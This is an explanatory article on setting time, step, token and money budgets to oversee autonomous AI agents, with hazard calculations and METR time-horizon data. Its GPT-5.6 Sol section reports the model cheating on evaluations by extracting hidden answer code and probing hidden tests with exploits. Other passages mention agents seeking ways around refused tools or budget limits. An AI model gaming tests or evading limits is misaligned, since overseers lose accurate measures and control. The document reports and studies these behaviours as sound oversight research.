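# Time and action budgets for overseeing autonomous AI agents

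## What a budget limits and why overseers use one

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action based on the results so far. Someone gives it a goal, such as repairing a program or answering a queue of customer complaints, and it then works for a long stretch without anyone directing its individual actions. A budget is the amount of time, actions, computation or money the agent may use before it must stop or have its allowance renewed. Many operators set one because agents cost money to run and can get stuck. An overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for what the agent does, also wants the budget to reduce the damage the agent does or help someone notice in time when it starts causing damage.

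Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents with ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." Programmers fix the behaviour of a conventional program before it starts, so they can inspect and test it in advance. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so an overseer cannot approve them beforehand but can limit how many it takes.

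### The loop and the counter

The AI developer Anthropic divides the loop into five stages in its agent software documentation. The model receives an instruction and a description of its tools. It replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The software around the model, commonly called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Those two stages repeat until the model replies without requesting a tool. The harness then delivers that last reply, along with the cost of the work.

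Anthropic's example starts with an instruction to fix the failing tests in a file. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the faulty file and the test file, edits the faulty one, and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model reports in plain text that the bug is fixed. Anthropic counts four turns, where a turn is one pass through the loop. The same work contains five steps, where a step is a single action such as a command or a tool call: a test run, two file reads, an edit, and a second test run. Everything from the instruction to the last reply is one run.

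Before each new pass through the loop, the harness adds up what the run has used and compares the total with the budget. Once the budget is used up, the harness stops calling the model. This cut-off does not depend on the model's cooperation, because the model only produces text and its requests have no effect until the harness carries them out. The cut-off does not undo anything the agent has already started.

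A cap of two turns would have ended Anthropic's example before the edit. With a cap of three, the file would have been repaired and the tests would have passed, but the run would have ended with a notice that it had reached its turn limit instead of a closing report. When a run ends because its budget is used up, the ending is called exhaustion. It differs from success, from failure, and from a safe stop, in which the agent ends its own run or hands it to a person because it cannot or should not go on. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that 79 of them merged exhaustion with failure. According to *Setting Limits*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, a test that hits a limit still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect". An overseer who relies on that score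 cannot tell whether the agent was one turn from finishing or making no progress.

An agent may not have a cap. Without one, the loop in Anthropic's software runs until the model finishes on its own, and the software company Vercel documents a type of agent that has no step limit unless the operator sets one. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a mode in which a second model checks the goal each time the agent tries to stop, and sends it back to work if the goal is unmet. In that mode, the run is designed to end only when the agent meets the goal or reaches the turn cap.

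Besides steps and turns, a harness can count tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens are the common measure of computation and the basis for pricing. A harness can also count wall-clock time, which is the actual time elapsed, so ten agents working in parallel for an hour use one hour.

### How small chances add up

The case for limiting any of these quantities rests on the statistical idea of hazard, the probability that an event happens at the next step, given that the run has lasted until then. Suppose that at every step an agent has a 1% chance of causing an out-of-scope effect, a change outside what its operator allowed. The chance of completing 100 steps without such an effect is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. That chance is just under 10% over 10 steps and about 87% over 200 steps.

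A run can also end before the budget runs out, which ends the exposure to risk. In Bouke's model, the agent may finish its task, stop safely or cause an out-of-scope effect at each step, and whichever happens first ends the run. If the agent in the example also has a 1% chance per step of finishing its task, the 63% risk falls to about 43% by Bouke's formula. Without a budget, the risk would rise no higher than 50%, because the agent would finish the task first in half of the runs. A budget reduces the risk most when the task is impossible and the agent never gives up, because then only an out-of-scope effect can end the run early, and its probability approaches certainty the longer the run is allowed to continue.

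The constant 1% is a simplification. Real hazards may rise or fall in the course of a run, and only data can settle which.

### Three things a budget may do

A budget can limit the opportunities for harm because each further step is another chance for something to go wrong. In Bouke's model, a larger budget never lowers the probability of an out-of-scope effect, whatever the hazards are, because a run of 200 steps contains a run of 100. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way under both budgets, which is doubtful if the agent knows its limit. A budget also doesn't prevent harm in the early steps, since an agent that deletes a database at its third step does so whether its budget is ten steps or a thousand. Foster similarly objects to cutting programs off once they exceed a limit, because by then the agent may have spent the money or done something irreversible. Foster therefore wants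 enforcement that predicts what an agent will use and intervenes earlier.

Besides limiting the number of chances an agent gets, a budget can limit the size of the project it can complete. Some harms take only one command, but others need a long process of exploring, failing and trying again, which an agent cannot finish if it runs out of steps halfway. The same limit applies to useful work. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a benchmark of long software projects on which attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens and no tested set-up succeeded on more than 30% of first attempts. How tight a budget must be to rule out a given project depends on the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. A cap on each run does not limit the total size of a project if the next run can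 continue where the last one ended. Anthropic's software, for example, lets an operator resume a finished session with everything the agent had read and done restored.

Finally, a budget can set when a person reviews an agent's work. The section on human oversight in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It proposes human decisions at defined points, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. A checkpoint is a planned pause of this kind, at which a person reviews the run and decides whether it may continue. Designers can attach a checkpoint to an event instead of a quantity. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) separates checkpoints that a specification attaches to particular actions from reviews that the coordinating software requests during the run,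 for example when costs accumulate. Both depend on someone having foreseen the dangerous action or the suspicious pattern. The main advantage of a checkpoint after every 50 steps is that it needs no such foresight, but it will often interrupt an agent that was doing nothing of interest. Reviewers also do worse when they face very frequent requests or have too little time for each.

These purposes can require different budgets. A cap that keeps spending down may still leave the agent enough room to carry out a harmful project, and good supervision may require pauses at intervals much shorter than the task. So an existing budget chosen to control costs is weak evidence that the agent is under adequate oversight.

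### Ending, pausing and permitting

Some limits end the run, and others pause it until someone renews the allowance, though the harness may do the same thing in both cases. The earlier agent with a 1% hazard per step could take its 100 steps in ten runs of ten. If an operator renews the budget nine times without looking, the chance of an out-of-scope effect is still 63%. Dividing the steps helps only if a reviewer notices a problem and acts on it, for example by stopping the run, correcting it or narrowing the task. Renewal can also happen by accident. In Anthropic's software, if a run hits its turn limit while another message from the operator is queued, the turn count restarts for that message, but the running total of money spent carries on.

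Foster's paper uses "budget" in a narrower sense, for an amount that the agent itself reasons about, using less as it runs low or asking for more. It uses "limit" for a constraint that the operating system imposes from outside. The wider sense of "budget" covers both, whether or not the agent knows the figure.

Budgets also differ from permissions. Permissions determine which tools an agent can use, which files it can change, and which addresses it can reach, while a budget limits how much it can do. According to Anthropic's documentation, when the harness refuses a tool, the model receives the refusal as a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refusal therefore does not end the run, and the agent may spend its remaining steps looking for a way around it.

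In Bouke's model, the hazard of an out-of-scope effect at each step is the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope, multiplied by the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. Permissions mainly reduce the second factor, while a cap on attempts changes neither factor but limits how long the agent is exposed to the hazard. Suppose that every out-of-scope attempt by the agent with the 1% hazard succeeds. Permissions that block nine attempts in ten would reduce the hazard to 0.1% and the chance of an out-of-scope effect over 100 steps from 63% to just under 10%. Cutting the run to ten steps reduces the chance by almost as much, but gives up nine tenths of the work. Where permissions can prevent the effect, they usually sacrifice less work than a budget does. There often seems to be room to tighten them, since the environment allowed the out-of-scope effect in 20 of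 the 22 incidents that Bouke audited. Budgets are useful where each action is permissible but the quantity is harmful, as when an agent that may send e-mail sends ten thousand messages, or where nobody knows in advance which action to forbid.

### Earlier proposals

Proposals to make AI safer by bounding its tasks predate today's agents. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed building advanced AI as a collection of services that deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". He reasoned that if a system's objective covers only a limited task and penalises resource use, then remote and long-term effects contribute nothing to it, and stronger optimisation squeezes out unrelated activity. However, he saw no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*,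 gave a mathematical version. Their agent works in episodes of a fixed number of timesteps, in a sealed room with a human operator, and maximises only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining reward to zero. Power over the outside world is then useless to the agent, because the reward it maximises is settled before it can have any effect outside. The design also includes a time limit, but only so that an episode cannot last forever. The safety argument depends on the sealed room and the agent's indifference to later episodes, and an agent with internet access and a step cap has neither by default. The proof also needs assumptions about how the agent models the world, and it covers only the long run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version, offers informal arguments for the period before that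 and concedes that the design is not practical.

### The order of decisions

Without such a proof, an overseer has to set the budget case by case, in an order that reflects which choices depend on others. The overseer first chooses a unit, such as steps, hours, tokens or money, because every later figure will use it. The overseer then needs to know how long a task the agent can finish, which determines what it can do within a given budget, and how its hazards change during a run, which determines how much risk a longer run adds. With those facts and a stated tolerance for harm, the overseer can calculate the budget's size. That figure may need correction if the agent will know its limit, because agents that know may hurry, give up early or look for a way round it. The overseer then has to make sure that the limit holds in practice and that a run leaves things in order when it is cut off.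 Human review comes next, because the number of pauses has to match the hours that competent reviewers have. After enough runs, the overseer can check the original figures against the logs and revise them.

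## Choosing what to count: clock time, steps, tokens or money

A budget that is tight in one unit can be loose in another, because agents differ in how fast they work, how much they do in each step and what their tokens cost. An operator can set limits in several units and end the run at the first one reached. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, allowed each coding agent 2 million tokens, two hours and 200 steps per task, and one set-up also had a $75 cost limit.

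### Clock time

An overseer can compare a clock budget directly with the time a person needs to respond. If someone looks at the run once an hour, a one-hour budget means the agent never works unseen for much longer than an hour. A step budget doesn't set such a limit, since 200 steps may take twenty minutes or a whole day. A clock budget also counts the time an agent spends waiting for a hung program, when it uses no steps or tokens.

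The harness still has to enforce a time limit. In *GateTruth* (2026), a test of agents that design computer chips, the harness checks time, tokens and tool calls only between calls, so one long command can run past the limit. A time-out on each command keeps the overshoot small. One set-up in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* allowed a Python script 120 seconds.

Clock time is a poor measure of how much work an agent can do before the limit, especially when many agents work at once. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics, with a system of coordinating agents. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it for about 88 hours. If all of them had run throughout, they would have accumulated 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of running time. The true total is lower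 because OpenAI added agents during the effort. According to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it moved them over from other problems after nearly 100 agents had settled a related question in about 50 hours.

All of this work would have fit within a four-day clock budget, so an overseer who budgets in clock time also needs to limit how many agents run at once or add up the hours of every agent.

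Speed also affects how much a single agent can do within a time limit. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave agents a wall-clock budget and measured how they spent it. For every model, running tools took 54% to 73% of the total time, more than generating text. The budget therefore mostly limited how much code an agent could run, and a faster computer would have let the same model do more in the same time.

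Evaluators sometimes set generous time limits so that slow models can finish. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) based its limits on its slowest model, which wrote 6.9 tokens per second, and allowed at least 1.5 times as long as that model would need to use its whole output allowance. This is fair for a test but would be a poor way to limit an agent in use. One model in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* wrote 94 tokens per second, and an agent working at that rate could write more than 13 times as much as the slowest model in the same time. Time limits for oversight are safer when based on the fastest agent likely to do the job.

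### Steps

Steps are easy to audit because each one leaves a log entry, so a reviewer can recount them. The total does not depend on the computer's speed or the model's price. Steps also fit the hazard calculation, which works step by step. However, they have no fixed size.

*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, counts one step when an agent clicks on a field, types some text and presses Enter in a single request, but three steps when it sends those actions separately. The benchmark also counts a request to wait as an action, so an agent can use up an allowance of actions while doing nothing.

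The differences become much larger when an agent can write scripts. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared agents that have a command line with agents that can only send single requests to a business platform. An agent with a command line can update dozens of records in one step by running a loop inside a single tool call. Without a command line, the agent needs an extra model turn for each record, so the same updates take dozens of steps. A step limit would not stop the loop from updating a thousand records.

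Suppose each change to a record has a 0.01% chance of damaging something outside the task. A step that changes one record has that same chance of causing damage, while a step that changes a thousand has a chance of about 9.5% if the errors are independent. Errors in a script often aren't independent, because one faulty condition can spoil every record at once.

Reading an agent's commands does not always show how many operations they carried out. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) measured how many operations agents write into a single action, but in one of its two test environments it counted a call inside a loop once, however often the loop ran. To learn how many records changed, an operator has to count the changes in the system that receives the commands, such as the database.

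Operators must also decide which actions count toward the budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) counted one unit per model turn in some experiments and one unit per request to another program in others, so three requests in one turn used one unit under the first method and three under the second. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted problem-solving actions but not routine file operations. All of these rules are workable, but a limit of "200 steps" is ambiguous until the operator writes down which rule applies.

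Step limits work best for an agent whose tools each do one small thing. For an agent with a command line, a step limit mainly restricts how often the agent can look at a result and choose what to do next. That restriction is useful, but it doesn't limit how much the agent can change.

### Tokens

A token budget limits reasoning even when it leads to no action. It can also cover parallel work if all the agents draw on one total, though dividing that total among sub-agents takes some care. According to OpenAI, the Navier–Stokes agents used about 130 billion output tokens. The count would be the same if one agent had written them over a century.

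The overseer needs to know which tokens the harness counts. At each turn, an agent's model usually reads the whole conversation so far. Suppose every turn adds 2,000 tokens. The model then reads 2,000 tokens at the first turn, 4,000 at the second and 400,000 at the 200th. If the harness counts these tokens in full each time, a budget of 2 million tokens lasts 44 turns.

Much of that reading is cached input, text that the model has already processed and can reuse with little computation. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which gave each run 10 hours and 5 million tokens, counted each cached input token as one tenth of a new input token and each output token as two. If cached input is counted this way but output is counted at the same rate as new input, the 2 million tokens in the example would last 132 turns. They would last longer under the token budget in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents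 That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, which counted only text that the model generated.

A suitable token limit also varies between models. *AGIBenchmark* raised two output limits before its main tests because even the highest ones it had planned cut off successful work by models that reason at length by default. A limit carried over from an older model may therefore stop a newer one partway through a task it could have finished.

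A token count measures little of what happens outside the model. A command that deletes a database may take twenty tokens, and a program the agent has started can run for hours without using any. An agent may also be able to call a model from inside its own programs, and a counter in the harness would miss those calls. *Agent in a Bottle* counted such calls against the same budget. A token budget works well for limiting how much an agent can reason and plan, as long as the model stays the same and a clock or step limit covers what its tools do.

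### Money

A budget set in money can cover different kinds of expense, such as a paid database search and an hour of model use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula, which multiplies the input and output tokens of each step by their prices, adds up the steps, then adds the charge for every tool call. The drawback is that the amount of work a dollar buys depends on the price list.

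The same amount of money can buy far more tokens with one model than with another. For *SEVERUS*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) took programs with existing mathematical proofs of correctness, removed parts of the proofs, and asked agents to rebuild them. The missing parts included lemmas, the smaller results that a main proof relies on. Each attempt ended once it had cost $5 or run for four hours. Two of the agents used the OpenAI models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A million input tokens, most of them cached, cost $0.26 with Sol and $0.014 with Luna, so $5 spent on input alone would buy about 19 million tokens with Sol and about 357 million with Luna.

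In tests by Silva and colleagues, Sol failed 107 attempts, having run out of money in 88 of them. Luna failed 126 and never reached $5. The four-hour limit ended 25 of those attempts, and Luna gave up or stopped by itself in the other 101. On tasks with at least 16 lemmas to rebuild, Luna's successful attempts took a median of 224 turns and 48 minutes of thinking and cost $0.49, compared with 78 turns, 11 minutes and $1.94 for Sol. On 44 tasks where Sol had run out of money, Luna worked for a median of 79 minutes, spent $0.73 and solved 16 of them.

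So the $5 cap controlled spending on both models, but it limited only Sol's activity. Luna could work until the four hours were up. An overseer who switches to a cheaper model and keeps the same dollar cap may allow many times more work than before. A price cut by the provider has the same effect, even if no one changes the settings.

A money limit can also be too high to matter. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, no run with a $75 limit ended because of it. Each run could use at most 2 million tokens, so it would have had to average at least $37.50 per million tokens to reach $75.

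Even the cost of a finished project can be ambiguous. Live Science reported that, according to OpenAI representatives, an effort like the Navier–Stokes one would cost a customer $15 million. In the blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) reached the same figure by pricing 300 billion output tokens at the public rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But those tokens covered every problem OpenAI had attempted, and only 130 billion were used on Navier–Stokes. At the same rate, those would cost $6.5 million, before any charge for input tokens.

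### Counting consequences

A step that reads a file can count much the same as a step that deletes it in all four units, but an operator can count the two separately. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tools by effect: pure tools only calculate, read tools read without changing anything, write tools make correctable changes, and destructive tools make irreversible ones. The paper's agents have instructions to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action.

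With labels like these, a run could be allowed 200 steps, of which at most five could send something outside or change a shared system, and any irreversible step would need a person's approval. Suppose that reading is harmless and that each consequential action has a 2% chance of doing harm. A run with 40 such actions has a 55% chance of at least one harmful result. Limiting the run to five lowers that chance to just under 10% and leaves the agent 195 steps for harmless work. The limit should count effects, not calls, because a single call can send an e-mail to a thousand people.

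Labels work badly for general-purpose tools. For *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a commercial coding agent listed every tool it had in one session and sorted their possible effects into ten classes, from writing a file to reaching a person. The command shell alone could produce five of the ten. A counter that only counts tools named "send" or "delete" would therefore leave out whatever the agent does through the shell. The operator could count every shell command against the small allowance, but the agent would soon use it up on harmless commands. It's usually better to confine the shell to a workspace where mistakes do little harm and to provide separate tools for outside actions, which the harness can count.

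*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and cloud services, proposes a risk budget alongside budgets for tool calls, tokens and time. Under the risk budget, the harness should refuse any change whose estimated probability of breaking a policy or a technical requirement is above a threshold. This check covers one change at a time, so small risks can still add up unless the operator also caps the number of changes. The estimates also need testing against realistic incidents, and Bilal and colleagues present the scheme as a design template that they have not tried on a working system.

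Bhati proposes an "autonomy budget" with three parts: money, risk and human attention. Risk includes how bad a failure would be, how far it would spread and whether someone could reverse it. Human attention covers the time people spend answering the agent's questions, reviewing and approving its work, and cleaning up after it. To choose between plans for a task, an organisation takes each plan's expected value and subtracts its cost, its expected losses from failure and the attention it needs, each multiplied by a weight that the organisation sets. Mandatory security rules apply whatever the result.

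Human attention can easily be the scarcest resource. Suppose a team can pay for 50 runs a day, each run needs 20 minutes of review, and the only reviewer has two hours free. The team can supervise only six runs a day, a limit that doesn't appear in a dollar budget.

The weighted sum allows a valuable enough plan to outweigh a high risk, so an overseer with a fixed tolerance for harm should set a separate limit on each part. Bhati also pictures the budget this way, as the region where all three limits hold. No measurements support the proposal yet. Money is easy to meter, but risk and attention will be rough estimates until an organisation has kept records for a while.

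### One task under four limits

Suppose that an operator asks an agent to find and repair a fault in a company's invoicing program. The budget is two hours, 200 steps, 2 million tokens and $10. A fast agent takes six steps a minute and a slow one takes one. Both use an average of 6,000 tokens per step, at $2 per million. In a third arrangement, ten copies of the slow agent work in parallel. They share the money and the tokens, but each has its own 200 steps. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* used a similar rule for a pair of agents, one writing code and one testing it, which shared their time and tokens but had separate step limits. If the fault turns out to be too hard to repair, the agents reach the limits after these numbers of minutes:

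| Limit | Fast agent | Slow agent | Ten slow agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 120 | **120** | 120 |
| 200 steps per agent | **33** | 200 | 200 |
| 2 million tokens, shared | 56 | 333 | **33** |
| $10, shared | 139 | 833 | 83 |

The fast agent runs out of steps, the slow agent runs out of time, and the ten parallel agents run out of tokens after a combined total of about 333 steps. If the ten had to share the 200 steps as well, they would stop after 20 minutes. If each had its own 2 million tokens, they would continue until the money ran out at 83 minutes. The $10 limit stops neither of the single agents, but if the model cost 18 times as much, which is the price ratio between Sol and Luna, the slow agent would run out of money after 46 minutes.

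The step limit stops the fast agent after 33 minutes, but a reviewer who checks once an hour would still be too late to correct it. The same reviewer would find the slow agent halfway through its two-hour run, with 60 steps to read and time left to intervene.

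## How long a task current agents can finish

A two-hour budget for repairing the invoicing program makes sense only if the agent can fairly reliably finish that kind of repair in two hours. The usual measure of what an agent can finish is its time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a running list of these measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

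### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When it has no reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates.

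The agent then attempts each task six times, with a limit on tokens and time for each run. A program scores the results. METR's staff look for cheating, which they normally score as failure, and check that the agent had enough tokens. The score is therefore meant to reflect what the agent can do with an ample budget.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve is

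chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* and β are the values that best fit the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, the 80% horizon is three hours. With a β of 0.6, it is only 1.2 hours.

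An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. The 12 hours refer to the expert's working time, not the agent's. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR doesn't publish exact running times, since they vary with the company serving the model and the software around it. An agent that needs a quarter of the human time would finish a 12-hour task in three hours, but it could also spend a whole day on a task that takes a person one hour and still fail.

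A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks the agent always completes with tasks it always fails. METR looked at OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Further attempts would probably not have raised the share solved much above two thirds, whereas three attempts would have solved 87.5% if each had a 50% chance of success on every task. Renewing the budget after a failure is therefore often a waste.

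Human time works as a measure of task length only when the parts of a task depend on each other. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide the problems among themselves. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

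### The latest measurements

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. It put the 50% horizon at 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Since 2023, the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161 days). For models released since 2024 alone, the doubling time was 89 days.

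Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. A METR employee noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because locating an agent's limit requires it to fail fairly often, and METR was running out of tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. The model at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours.

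The lengths of the long tasks are also the least certain. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, METR had measured human times for only five. In a later analysis of its methods, METR calculated that 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a task estimated at 12 hours could take anywhere from three to 48 hours. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its list that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

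Small choices can change a result substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR found no sign that the model had been trained on those tasks. The horizon fell because the model had done very well on a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code.

The growth rate is more dependable than any single horizon. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between two people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every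 model's horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the growth rate.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

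METR usually scores cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave a horizon of over 270 hours. Discarding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

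The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful of the three for an overseer who wants to know how much legitimate work the agent will finish. It may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had tried. The 270-hour figure is more relevant to what the agent might get done if it ignores its instructions, but only where the real environment has similar loopholes.

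#### Models since then

Assessing the strongest models of late 2026 requires newer measurements than these, but METR does not produce a time horizon for every model. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without one. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September on a separate set of five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning.

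*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. It added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the results useful. An agent's time horizon may therefore be very long for coding but short for deciding what to code.

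As a rough extrapolation, ten months of growth from Opus 4.6's 12-hour coding horizon would give about 60 hours if the horizon doubles every 131 days, and almost 130 hours if it doubles every 89. The Planned Obsolescence post gives a guess of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, on the kind of software tasks METR uses.

Agents appear to finish much shorter tasks in everyday work than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from models' general benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about tasks inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models of September 2026, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate from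 real work, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes.

Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, and part from real assignments that nobody could have completed as written, an objection Naam discusses. But we should expect some gap, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. METR also compares the agent with a newcomer to the project, and an employee who knows the program well might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. An organisation's records of its own agents' successes and failures are a better guide than a published horizon.

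### How quickly success falls with length

A 50% chance of success is too low for most uses, so overseers will want to know how short a task must be before the agent is reliable. METR publishes an 80% horizon but not a 99% one. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Anyone who wants a 99% figure has to assume how the success rate changes with task length.

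*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) makes the simplest assumption, which is that an agent has a constant chance of failing the task during each minute the task would take a human. This is a constant hazard per human minute instead of per step. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. An agent with a 12-hour horizon, for example, completes half of all 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. One possible reason for the constant hazard is that a long task consists of many smaller ones in sequence, and the agent must get every one right because it rarely recovers from a mistake.

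If an agent's 50% horizon is *h*, this model gives a horizon of *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5 for a chance of success *p*. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

Later analysts fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to let the hazard change. The chance of success is 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ), where κ is the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is less than 1. Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton (2026) found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans, and that Ord then gave up the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that agents' hazard rates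 "systematically decline as the task goes on."

The choice of curve greatly affects the estimated task length. The table shows how long a task an agent with a 12-hour horizon could complete at various chances of success. METR's results for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of roughly 0.6 in METR's formula.

| Chance of success | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.7 | METR's curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
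| 99% | 10 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 49 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 10% | 40 hours | 67 hours | 467 hours |

The three curves agree only at 50%, and overseers often care more about the other rows. Someone who needs near-certain success could assign ten minutes of work or only 20 seconds, depending on the curve. Someone who wants a harmful project to be out of the agent's reach needs the bottom row, or an even lower probability, since a 10% chance of success is still too high. That project might have to be 40 hours long or 467, again depending on the curve.

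METR's data don't show which curve is right. METR fitted various curves to part of the data and tested how well they predicted the rest. The Weibull curve and METR's usual one did about equally well. A version of METR's curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that the data are too sparse to estimate each model's slope separately.

The 80% horizons in METR's list are also indirect estimates. METR fits a single curve with two parameters, so results on hard tasks affect the estimate for easy ones. METR (2026) notes that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent has improved on tasks it rarely solves. Better results on short tasks can likewise lower the 50% horizon. When METR changed the results of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

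Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. The step from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A smooth curve drawn from 12 hours down to a few minutes passes through that flat stretch, which is another reason to distrust the top row of the table.

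### Whether failure becomes less likely during a run

The Weibull fits do not show that the hazard of failure falls during a task, because they compare different tasks and do not follow any one task from beginning to end. If the hazard did fall, an agent that had worked for ten hours without failing would be less likely to fail in the next hour than one that had just started, which would be a reason to renew its budget.

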